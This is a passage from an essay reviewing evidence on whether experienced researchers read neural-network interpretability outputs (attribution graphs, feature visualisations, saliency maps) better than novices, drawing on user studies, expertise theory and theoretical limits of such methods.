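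Anthropic gives a similar estimate, "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Lindsey and Ameisen work at Anthropic, so both estimates may rest on the same people's experience. Neither estimate includes a success rate. Two hours may be enough to reach a satisfying explanation of a graph, but reaching a correct one could take longer. Lindsey and colleagues would like to measure systematically how long it takes to get from a new behaviour to a correct, validated hypothesis about it, and they list this as an open problem.

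According to the companion post, a reader starts at the model's output, picks out the features that most influence it, and guesses each one's role from the passages that activate it most strongly. The reader then groups features with similar roles and revises the groups by trial and error until the graph makes sense. The post's author spent several days annotating the graph for the Dallas prompt by hand, working from printed activations, before deciding to automate the job.

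At this pace, someone who did nothing else for a working year of 2,000 hours would read about 1,000 graphs, as many cases as a fast chick sexer handles in an hour. Even at that rate, chick sexers needed months of practice with their answers checked to become accurate. A graph offers more to study than a chick does, and a reader may learn several things from one. But a reader who relies on graphs alone will see few examples of any one pattern, and will need to learn as much as possible from each.

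### The case for the trained eye

Researchers who defend this kind of looking often compare it with early microscopy. According to Olah and colleagues, microscopes languished as scientific instruments for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, but it led to a new science. Olah and colleagues say that people in interpretability worry that their own qualitative results seem unscientific, but that the history of the microscope suggests a young field should expect such results.

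Olah and colleagues draw on Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop to argue that interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on what to study or how to judge the results. Some researchers want benchmarks that score interpretability methods, and others want studies of whether the methods help users. Olah and colleagues propose using the standards of natural science instead. A researcher would examine a network as a biologist examines an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. For example, someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. However, each claim covers only a tiny part of the network.

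People discovered high-low frequency detectors by looking at network images. A benchmark would not have suggested them, because it compares answers to a question somebody has already thought of. This is a better argument for looking than an appeal to authority. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about attribution graphs, which they compare to the careful cataloguing of finch beaks that preceded the theory of evolution. In their view, the graphs supply hypotheses that must then be tested by experiments on the model.

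Many researchers doubt that units have the clear meanings readers give them, as *Zoom In* acknowledges, and Olah recalls a longtime colleague telling him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was bullshit. The comparison with microscopy can't resolve these doubts, because microscopes are already known to have worked. Trained astronomers with good telescopes drew canals on Mars that did not exist. Olah and colleagues also give a warning from cell biology. Of the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much like crystals, was badly wrong.

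In *Do We See Through a Microscope?* (1981), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people learn to see with a microscope, and come to trust it, by doing things with it and not just by looking. A biologist injecting fluid into a cell can watch the glass needle go through the cell wall as she pushes it. With enough practice of this kind, she learns to tell the cell's own structure from marks caused by the lens or the slide preparation.

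Hacking also described a way to check the microscope. A technician draws a grid with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically until it is too small to see, and deposits metal in the pattern. Under the microscope, the grid and its letters reappear. Since the technician made the grid, we know what is on it without having to trust the microscope. And if microscopes that work on different physical principles all show the same structure in a cell, it would be a strange coincidence if they had all produced the same artefact.

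The network equivalent of pushing the needle is to change an input or a weight and see whether the activation moves as predicted. The equivalent of the grid is a network whose structure someone knows in advance, such as the small "toy" models Olah describes, in which researchers choose the features and then look at how the network stores them. Hacking's argument supports the comparison with microscopy, but it also changes what counts as training, because thousands of hours spent scrolling through images are not equivalent to thousands of hours spent making and testing predictions.

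### How much experience proves

The theory of expertise and the accounts of training can be combined into an argument about what a reader's experience is worth:

1. Skill at reading network images requires cues that have a stable relation to what the network does.
2. Learning those cues requires prompt and accurate feedback.
3. Networks can supply that feedback, because a reader can run the network and compare the result with a prediction.
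4. In practice, readers seldom collect it.
5. A reader's experience is therefore weak evidence of skill.

The cues within a single trained network are stable. The weights don't change, so the same input normally produces the same activations, and families of related units give a reader repeated examples of one pattern. But readers also want to apply what they have learned to other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, and they saw some low-level features again in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. In 2020 they called this evidence anecdotal. They also pointed out that two different units, perhaps one for fur texture and one for dog bodies, can respond to nearly the same photographs. Judging whether networks resemble each other depends partly on trained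 readers, so the resemblance is hard to use as proof that their training carries over.

Later layers are harder to read. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah discusses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Its early layers looked familiar, but towards the end of the network his team found units very different from anything they had seen before. One responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana". Another responded to alarm clocks, early times of day and pictures of pancakes, and seemed to stand for morning. A reader trained on InceptionV1 would have been right to see yellow in the first unit's images but could easily have missed that the unit also responds to text.

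Language models differ even more. They contain attention heads, which move information between words and have no counterpart in networks like InceptionV1. Olah also says that superposition is much more common in language models than in vision models, and that the language-model neurons with one clear meaning tend to respond to very common things. Beginners learn most easily from these neurons. In Hogarth's terms, they practise on a biased sample, and may come to expect clear meanings that most of the network lacks. The cues are therefore stable enough for people to develop skill within one network, and probably across the early layers of similar vision networks. Some cues clearly don't hold for a new architecture, and there is much less reason to assume that the others do.

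Good evidence supports the need for feedback, though people can probably learn some things without it. A person who looks at enough units may notice recurring types without ever hearing whether a label is right, and noticing a new type is valuable in itself. This kind of learning mostly improves how people describe units, and perhaps how quickly they guess. They need results from outside the picture to find out which guesses are wrong.

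The easiest way to check a guess about a unit is to look at more of its top images, but this check is misleading. If a reader guesses that a unit responds to dog faces, the next page of images will nearly always fit the guess, because the browser ranked both pages by how strongly the images activate the unit. The reader has seen only the images that activate the unit most, but is making a claim about every input. A mentor's approval has a similar weakness if the mentor learned from the same pages.

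Better feedback is available, and Olah points out that neuroscientists would envy it. A researcher can record every neuron in a network without damaging it, see every connection, and send a colleague an exact copy. Activation claims are easy to check once the reader has stated the guess precisely enough for an input to contradict it. Causal claims take more effort to check, but Birardi and Paulo show how to score them. They tested whether the labels on the hand-labelled graph for the Dallas prompt could be used to steer the model. Starting from prompts about each of the other 49 states, they suppressed the features for that state and amplified the features that people had labelled as belonging to Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin in 38 of 49 cases. It switched in 40 cases with labels from their automatic procedure, and in none with randomly chosen features.

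The human labels evidently captured something that matters to the model's answer. However, the test covered only one graph, and people had labelled only the Texas side of each swap. The test was also fairly forgiving, because a swap counted as a success if any one of several combinations of feature groups worked. It did not establish how the model finds the answer, and Birardi and Paulo say that their method does not fully identify the mechanism. Readers therefore get only partial feedback on their claims about mechanisms, since a failed prediction can show that a reader is wrong, but a successful one is compatible with several mechanisms. Olah also admits that he has no satisfactory general definition of a feature, which makes it hard to say exactly what a correct interpretation would contain.

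The least certain part of the argument is how often readers collect feedback. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) found that researchers in one part of the field had tested few of the claims they based on saliency maps. The session run by Kerrigan and colleagues ended without scores, and the number of graphs on Neuronpedia measures what people generated, not what they checked. There are also good examples of testing, such as the series of tests that Olah's team ran on curve detectors, and published work on attribution graphs usually includes some experiments on the model. Readers who type test sentences into a browser also get feedback that no paper records.

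A test published in a paper is not necessarily good training. Researchers tend to run their most careful experiments on interpretations they already believe, and papers have little room for failed guesses. To learn from feedback as chick sexers do, a reader would have to write down a prediction for each unit before running the network, and count the wrong ones. None of the accounts by Olah, Kerrigan and colleagues or the companion post describes anyone doing this routinely. It would take a few seconds per guess for single features, and rather longer for graphs.

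The conclusion follows if readers do skip this step, but it doesn't show that experienced readers lack skill. Fingerprint examiners get little feedback on real cases, yet they made far fewer mistakes than students. Olah says that it is "very easy to misunderstand" neural networks, and he doesn't ask anyone to accept an interpretation on the basis of the hours he has spent. Those hours are a good reason to test his guess about a unit before a stranger's, but finding out whether his guess is also more likely to be right requires scores like those Borowski and colleagues collected when they gave experienced and inexperienced readers the same task.

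## Whether experienced readers do better than novices

Borowski and colleagues expected people who knew neural networks to be better at reading images of units than people who didn't, but they found no significant difference among 23 people doing one kind of task. This is surprising given the large gap between fingerprint examiners and students. Members of the same group later cited the result when they began recruiting participants online instead of looking for experts.

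### Choosing between two photographs

The experiments used a forward prediction task, in which a reader uses reference images for a unit to predict how it will respond to a new input. In the fullest version, the reader saw 18 reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, nine that activated it most and nine that activated it least. Two new photographs appeared in the middle of the screen, one from each extreme of the channel's activation range. The reader clicked the one they thought activated the channel more and rated their confidence from one to three. There was no time limit, and the screen showed the correct answer after every trial. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

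The first experiment tested ten experts on 45 units, so its results don't describe novices. The experts chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with dataset examples. They were also more confident with dataset examples and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. With no reference images, they did little better than chance. They did only slightly better than usual on nine units from a set that researchers had picked because the images looked easy to interpret.

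In the second experiment, 10 experts and 13 laypeople saw the same images. Borowski and colleagues simplified the instructions for the laypeople, telling them that a computer program had favourite images and asking which photograph would be another favourite. Each person completed 160 main trials, 20 for every combination of image type and layout. With 18 reference images, the two groups together scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with dataset examples. With one reference image, they scored about 64% and 73%.

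The test found no significant difference between experts and laypeople (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = 0.44). If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 44% of the time. The difference between synthetic images and dataset examples also did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.53). The experiment could detect differences between image types much more easily than differences between groups, because every participant saw both kinds of image and a participant's general skill affected both scores. The advantage of dataset examples was clear (F = 230.2).

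An "expert" was loosely defined as someone who was familiar with convolutional networks or had worked with them. Experts did not need to have read many units, or to have read them accurately. Most also knew about feature visualisation. Borowski and colleagues divided them into people who knew only the networks, people who had heard or read about feature visualisation, and people who had used it. With synthetic images, accuracy fell with expertise in the first experiment and rose with it in the second, but some of these subgroups contained only one person, so neither trend is strong evidence. Computational neuroscientists, many of whom knew similar images from research on animal brains, did about as well as machine-learning researchers.

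The laypeople also didn't remain complete novices. They told the researchers that feedback after every trial helped them find new strategies. If they caught up with the experts in the first few dozen trials, an average over all 160 would partly hide the early gap. Borowski and colleagues don't report accuracy by trial number, so readers can't check this from the paper.

They do report two weaker signs of learning. At the end of the first experiment, participants repeated six trials for each type of reference image. Accuracy on the repeated trials rose slightly with dataset examples and fell slightly with synthetic images. It rose most without reference images, when participants had no information about the unit to interpret, and many said they remembered the trials. In the second experiment, participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images were before and after the session, and the ratings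 improved significantly for one of three units. These results are not good evidence that people became better at reading the images, but they don't rule it out.

It is also unclear how much interpretation the task requires. Participants mentioned matching colours, edges, orientations, repeated patterns and small objects. A few pointed out that they could work by elimination. If one photograph clearly resembled the images that activated the unit least, the other had to be the answer. A reader could do this without any idea of what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and they don't know how the participants did it. Professional chick sexers often can't explain their decisions either, but they only have to sort the birds, whereas a reader of network images is supposed to produce a statement about the network. This experiment did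 not score any such statements.

### Covering part of a photograph

A reader who picks the right photograph may still not know which part of it activates the unit. Synthetic images are supposed to help, because they contain only things that raised the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether they do.

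They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a plain square, much as Zeiler and Fergus had done with the Pomeranian. They tried the square in every position and kept the versions with the lowest and highest remaining activation. The reader saw both, together with nine reference images, and had to choose which covered version activated the unit more. This task tests a causal claim, in the sense used for the dog-face unit, whereas choosing a photograph tests an activation claim.

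The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed responses from the 250 who passed their checks for attention and effort. Each of five groups of 50 saw a different kind of reference image. Participants who saw reference images had to get all four trials in a practice block right before they could start. They received no feedback on the 18 main trials. The table shows their accuracy alongside the accuracy of the ten experts who chose between photographs.

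| Reference images | Choosing between photographs (10 experts) | Choosing between covered versions (crowd workers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67–68% |
| Dataset examples | 92% | 66–67% |

The two columns come from different participants, so comparisons within a column are safest. Reference images raised accuracy by more than 30 points in the photograph task but by only about seven in the covering task. In the covering task, dataset examples lost their large advantage over synthetic images, but synthetic images did not outperform them. A mixture of both kinds was no better, and neither were photographs blurred everywhere except in the region that most affected the unit.

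Even the seven points need some qualification, because Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that a person could score about 63% with either of two simple rules that ignore the unit. One is to always choose the version that leaves the main object visible. The other is to always choose the version in which the square covers the area with less variation, such as a patch of blue sky. The reference images therefore added only about four or five points to what these rules would achieve. People are evidently much worse at predicting which part of a photograph activates a unit than at predicting which photograph activates it more.

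Readers also disagreed with one another a good deal. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here, p_o is the share of trials on which two people give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest average kappa was 0.40, which corresponds to agreeing on 70% of trials if the two answers are equally common. Some of this agreement probably came from shared habits. Readers' choices were most similar to those of a program that picked the version with less of the eye-catching area covered. Readers agreed relatively little with one another when they saw synthetic images, perhaps because people are less used to them.

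The study's two first authors were the closest it had to a group of practised readers. They had designed the task, and they answered every set of photographs in all five conditions, so they saw the same photographs repeatedly. They did 1 to 6% better than the crowd workers. Zimmermann and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what people can achieve, though two people can't establish that for everyone. Still, given their advantages, the two might have been expected to do much better than crowd workers who spent less than seven minutes on the experiment.

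The gap is larger when experts from one experiment are compared with novices from another. To check that crowd workers gave sensible results, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the photograph task with 260 of them. The crowd workers scored 65% with synthetic images and 84% with dataset examples, compared with 82% and 92% for the ten experts in the laboratory. Expertise may not explain the 17-point gap on synthetic images, because the crowd workers did only nine main trials each, at home, on a narrower selection of units. When experts and laypeople took the test in the same laboratory, on another set of units, they averaged 72% with synthetic images and did not differ significantly. The units and the setting can apparently change scores by ten points or more, so comparing experts and novices across experiments isn't informative.

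### Harder photographs and newer networks

InceptionV1 is an old network, and readers might find newer ones easier or harder. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the photograph task to more than 1,900 crowd workers, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. With dataset examples, readers scored around 80% on every network. None was easier to read than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were, if anything, harder. Readers did better with dataset examples than with synthetic images on every network where both were tested.

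Readers did much worse after a small change to the task, which is the more important finding for judging them. In the standard version, the two photographs are the ones in the collection that activate the unit most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers also used less extreme photographs, beginning at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the collection does. Accuracy dropped sharply with dataset examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. The researchers tested the 95th and 85th percentiles only with dataset examples, and accuracy continued to fall.

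The harder photographs might activate the unit for a different reason from the reference images, which would make the test unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very strong responses. This makes a different reason less likely, although a polysemantic unit could respond to several things without producing separate peaks. Units that were easy to interpret in the standard version of the test were not always easy in the harder one.

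A score of 92% shows that a reader can recognise the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Most inputs activate the unit far less, and untrained readers who have seen nine or 18 pictures appear to know little about how it responds to them. Someone who has studied thousands of units might do better, because they could recognise the type of unit and recall what else such units respond to. The 2023 experiment did not compare readers with different amounts of experience, so it can't show whether this happens.

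Klein, Brendel and Wichmann tried to find the most that synthetic images can explain by giving people a matching task with five sets of natural images. They concluded, in the words of their 2023 paper's title, that *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*. The developers of two newer visualisation methods, MACO (tested with 174 participants) and VITAL (published in 2025), are more optimistic and report improvements over earlier synthetic images. Better results with a new kind of image are a reason to use it, but they do not show whether practice would help readers get more out of it.

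### Readers of saliency maps

Researchers have run many experiments on saliency maps, but very few compare experienced and inexperienced readers. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies in which people used saliency maps to do a task. Two examined expertise in AI, and one examined expertise in the subject of the pictures.

In one of the two AI studies, participants looked for faults in an image classifier, and AI experts relied more on saliency maps than less experienced participants did. This doesn't show that the experts read the maps better, and Müller describes studies in which maps made people more willing to accept a network's wrong answers. In the other study, participants classified images with the help of saliency maps, and experts benefited no more than laypeople.

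Müller thinks the task explains the second result. A saliency map only shows locations, so it won't help with a task that doesn't depend on knowing them, however much the reader knows about networks. Some of the reviewed tasks did not seem to depend on the maps. In one, people estimated ages from photographs of faces with the help of a network's predictions, and they were equally accurate with normal and distorted maps. An experiment of this kind could not detect skill at reading maps, because participants did not need to read them.

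The study of subject-matter expertise tested radiologists looking for broken bones. The more expert ones benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones. Colours mattered more for the less expert ones, who did better with an ordinary heat map than with one coloured red or blue according to whether there was a fracture. These radiologists were experts on X-rays, not on networks, but the result suggests that an experiment showing everyone the same coarse map would miss any advantage experts get from detail.

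The review suggests that researchers have done little work on expertise, but it offers little evidence about what expertise does. Two studies with different tasks and measures can't support a general conclusion. Müller also included studies regardless of their quality, and says that requiring them to report a statistical analysis would have excluded almost half.

### Why the experts had no clear lead

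The comparison by Borowski and colleagues remains the most direct evidence on readers of unit images, and a non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to find one. Suppose that laypeople get 80% of trials right and experts get 85%. The number of trials needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

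n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900.

At 160 trials per person, the experts completed 1,600 trials and the laypeople 2,080. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but trials by the same person are not, because someone who is good at the task will tend to do well on all 160. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the divisor would be 2.59, and the experts' trials would be equivalent to about 620 independent ones and the laypeople's to about 800.

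A five-point advantage could therefore easily have gone undetected. A ten-point advantage would be harder to miss, because distinguishing 80% from 90% takes only about 200 independent trials per group. For comparison, fingerprint examiners beat novices by about 15 points on prints obscured by visual noise. The experiment with unit images probably rules out a gap that large between its two groups, but not a smaller one that might matter to someone who interprets hundreds of units.

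Another possible reason, though at best a partial one, is that the task was too easy. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range, and with dataset examples participants were right about nine times out of ten, which left experts little room to do better than novices. Synthetic images left plenty of room, but the experts' results with them were no more impressive. Skill can also make a difference on easy items, as it did when fingerprint examiners and students judged randomly paired prints.

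A more convincing explanation is that the experts weren't experts at this task. People can understand convolutional networks, and even train several, without ever guessing what a unit responds to and finding out whether they were right. Nobody would expect an engineer who designs X-ray machines to be good at finding tumours. Fingerprint examiners and chick sexers had spent years making the same judgements that researchers tested. Some participants in the photograph task had used feature visualisations, but as a group they had no comparable practice. The result is therefore good evidence that general knowledge of networks gives little advantage in matching images to units, but weak evidence about people like Olah, who have spent thousands of hours looking at individual neurons.

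The layout of the task may also have reduced the value of experience. With up to 18 reference images on the screen, laypeople did not need to remember what units of that type usually respond to. The images helped them much as the instruction sheet helped novice chick sexers. Experience might be more useful when there is only one reference image, or when a reader has to decide which of several plausible features the unit detects.

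The covering task gives some reason to doubt that practice would make a large difference. It was hard enough for skilled readers to stand out, but the two researchers who knew it best did only slightly better. The reference images may not contain the information that a better reader would need. The task was also a coarse measure of skill. The square covered about 16% of the photograph, so a reader who knew that a unit responded to eyes and one who thought it responded to whole faces would often give the same answer. In some trials, the two versions activated the unit almost equally, and accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was small. Neither task tested whether readers could explain how earlier units produce the activation, which is where experience of many circuits might matter most.

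Later experiments were not designed to test whether experienced readers do better than novices. Borowski and colleagues suggested that future studies might not need experts, and using crowd workers made it possible to test hundreds of units. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues let people take part only once because practice might bias the comparison between networks. This rule was sensible for that comparison, but it excluded repeat participants, whose results could have shown whether practice helps.

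Zimmermann and colleagues rejected 10,570 responses solely because the worker had taken part before, which amounts to roughly 260 sessions at 40 main trials each. They published the rejected responses along with the accepted ones, and participants received feedback on every trial. If the anonymised records allow a worker's sessions to be linked, researchers could check whether people did better the second time. The workers who returned may have been unusually keen or unusually good, so they should be compared with themselves in their first session rather than with everyone else. Two or three sessions are far short of thousands of hours, but they would provide a first measurement of how quickly people improve, if they improve at all.

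## What an image can and cannot show about a network

An image limits what any reader can learn from it, even one who has studied units for thousands of hours. If two networks produce the same image, a reader who has only that image has no basis for giving different answers about them. If the correct answers differ, giving the same answer for both will be wrong for at least one network.

### A limit on every reader

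Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Let F be a fact about a network, such as whether a unit responds to fur. Let V be the image and R the reader's answer. If the network can affect the answer only through the image, then

I(F; R) ≤ I(F; V).

A reader's answer cannot contain more information about the network than the image does. Training can bring the answer closer to that limit by teaching the reader to notice more of what is in the image, but raising the limit requires a better image.

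The inequality limits information rather than accuracy. Suppose 90% of the units in a layer respond to fur. A reader who knows this can always answer "fur" without looking at the image and be right 90% of the time, although I(F; R) is zero because the answer never varies. An accuracy score therefore means little unless we know what the reader would have scored without the image.

Background knowledge can also help a reader learn more from an image. For a reader with background knowledge K, the limit becomes I(F; R | K) ≤ I(F; V | K). The right side can be larger than it was without K, because K may rule out some of the networks that would otherwise fit the image. Long experience with InceptionV1 could help in this way if the next network resembles it.

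### Two functions with the same peak

Imagine a unit whose activation depends on a single number, x, which runs from 0 for a picture with no fur to 1 for a picture full of it. Here are two such units:

f(x) = x⁴ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)⁴.

Both f and g have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. A program that searches for the most activating input will therefore reach x = 1 for both and draw the same picture of fur. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.06 and g is about 0.94. The first unit responds strongly only when the picture is almost full of fur, while the second responds strongly to a moderate amount.

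A reader who sees only the peak has no basis for choosing between the two units. Guessing 0.5 for the activation at x = 0.5 gives an error of about 0.44 for both units, and any other guess makes the error larger for one of them. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, if two functions share a visualisation, any method of predicting their outputs from it will be wrong about at least one function by at least half the largest gap between their outputs.

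More pictures of the same kind would hardly help, because the top nine photographs from a large collection would probably all lie close to x = 1, where both units are very active. A single measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish the units. The limit therefore depends on what the investigator chose to display, and it may explain why crowd workers did much worse when the test photographs were less extreme.

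### When the extremes determine the rest

Geirhos and colleagues asked what a reader would already have to know about a unit to infer the rest of its behaviour from its extremes. They assumed a perfect feature visualisation, which gives the reader the inputs that activate the unit most and least, and both activation values. Real feature visualisations only approximate this.

A reader with no skill can guess the value halfway between a unit's two extremes and never be wrong by more than half its range. The main theorem shows that for many kinds of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any unit, another function of the same kind has the same visualisation, and the method will be wrong about that function by at least half the range for some input. In the table, "no" means that the reader has no guarantee, although some predictions may still be right.

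| What the reader knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation for a new input? | Can they tell if the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| Its activation only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| Its activation is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the inputs | No | No |
| Its steepness stays below a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
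| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the guaranteed error is smaller, at a quarter of the range. The straight-line functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. Units in real image networks have thousands of inputs and are far from straight-line functions, so a reader who relies on the extremes alone has no guarantee.

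### Synthetic images inside the network

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead, while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. Most networks have not been tampered with, so the researchers designed a check to use on ordinary ones.

The researchers used the final layer of InceptionV1, where each unit corresponds to one class, so what it should detect is known. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured the similarity between pairs of images at each layer by the rank correlation of their activations, then rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0.

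In the first two-thirds of the network, synthetic images scored close to 0 for similarity to photographs of their own class. A synthetic cat was about as similar there to photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers limited the comparison to ten randomly chosen classes, with ten synthetic images each, because they estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years.

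Synthetic images look strange, and a network might process any strange picture differently. To test this, the researchers used two more collections of photographs, one containing none of the classes the network had learned. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still activated the network much more similarly to each other than synthetic images did to photographs. So ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result, although the synthetic images may be stranger than anything in either collection.

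Low similarity in the earliest layers is not a serious problem, because a picture can have odd colours and edges and still show recognisable parts of a cat. Low similarity in the middle layers matters more, since researchers describe those layers as detecting object parts. A claim about what activates the cat unit can still hold, because the synthetic image does activate it. A claim about mechanism is more doubtful, because a reader who uses the synthetic image to work out which parts the network combines may be describing a process that doesn't occur with photographs. However, the check covered one network and one visualisation method, and did not cover units in the hidden layers.

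Dataset examples pass the check automatically because they are photographs, but they can still mislead. If all the cows in a collection stand on grass, the top images for a unit that responds to grass may all show cows. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would also pass. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend feature visualisation only for exploration.

### Regularisers and readable images

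The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems compares tuning regularisers to trying several statistical analyses and keeping the one that gives a significant result. Psychologists can guard against this by publishing their analysis plan in advance, but the essay notes that people who make feature visualisations have no similar practice.

If a network uses fine-grained patterns in photographs, removing such patterns from the visualisations hides part of what a unit responds to and makes the unit seem more like human vision than it is. According to the essay, nobody has shown conclusively that networks never use these patterns.

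Critics of the method have to make similar choices. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues stopped the optimisation after 6, 32 or 512 steps, depending on which version of each picture looked best. They say there is no principled way to decide when to stop. Longer runs gave similar but oversaturated pictures, so the choice probably mattered little for that figure.

A regulariser can lower or raise the limit on what a reader could learn from a picture. If it makes every picture look more like a photograph, two units that differ only in their response to fine-grained patterns may produce the same picture. But a regulariser can also reveal more about a unit, such as a linear one with activation w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and inputs between 0 and 1. Maximising the activation sets each input with a positive weight to 1 and each input with a negative weight to 0, so the picture shows only the signs of the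 weights. Subtracting a penalty of (λ/2)(x₁² + … + xₙ²) changes the best value for an input with a positive weight to wᵢ/λ, as long as this is no more than 1, so the brightness of the picture shows how large each positive weight is. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could help with linear functions, though most units are not so simple.

Researchers should measure whether a particular regulariser helps or harms. Comparing pictures made with several settings would show which details depend on the settings. Details that appear in all of them could still come from a regulariser they share, so running the same procedure on a network with random weights would also be useful. Anything that looks equally meaningful in the resulting pictures cannot be a product of training.

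### Saliency maps from randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps from a trained network with maps from a network of the same design but with random weights. If a method gives nearly the same map for both, a reader cannot use that map to find out what the network learned.

In one test, researchers replaced the weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, in 17 stages, working backwards from the output. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, hardly changed. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly reports that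 all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

After several stages of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map. But the map's signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. A reader looking only at the map's brightness would have noticed little change. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, so the bird's shape comes from the photograph. Some saliency maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network.

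In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Integrated Gradients maps of these networks still showed the shape of a handwritten digit. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of pictures may have caused some of the failures. When a picture contains only a digit, a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond to it because nothing else is there. Similar maps from the two networks would then not show that the method ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they put two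 pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures when the network was random and only the espresso after training.

This is a good defence of guided backpropagation as a method, because it shows that the maps can depend on what the network learned. It helps much less with reading a map of an ordinary photograph. A map that highlights the only object in the picture may be faithful, but if an untrained network produces the same map, the map is not evidence of training.

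Comparing maps also has problems. Speckled noise that changed completely with every new set of weights would easily pass the test, although nobody could learn anything from it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the test. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomisation, instead of scoring how similar two maps are.

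Passing the test is weak evidence for a method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) finds that two existing methods pass once they account for the gradients of all the classes instead of only the chosen one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises its own model and takes the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

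### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

Even when a map depends on the weights, networks with opposite behaviours can produce the same one. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions for an input add up to the network's output for that input minus its output for a baseline, such as an all-black picture. If a network f has only one input feature, the attribution for an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 is therefore f(1) − f(0), whatever f does elsewhere.

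A positive attribution does not show that increasing a feature would increase the output. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the feature has an attribution of 1 in each case. At x = 1, however, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

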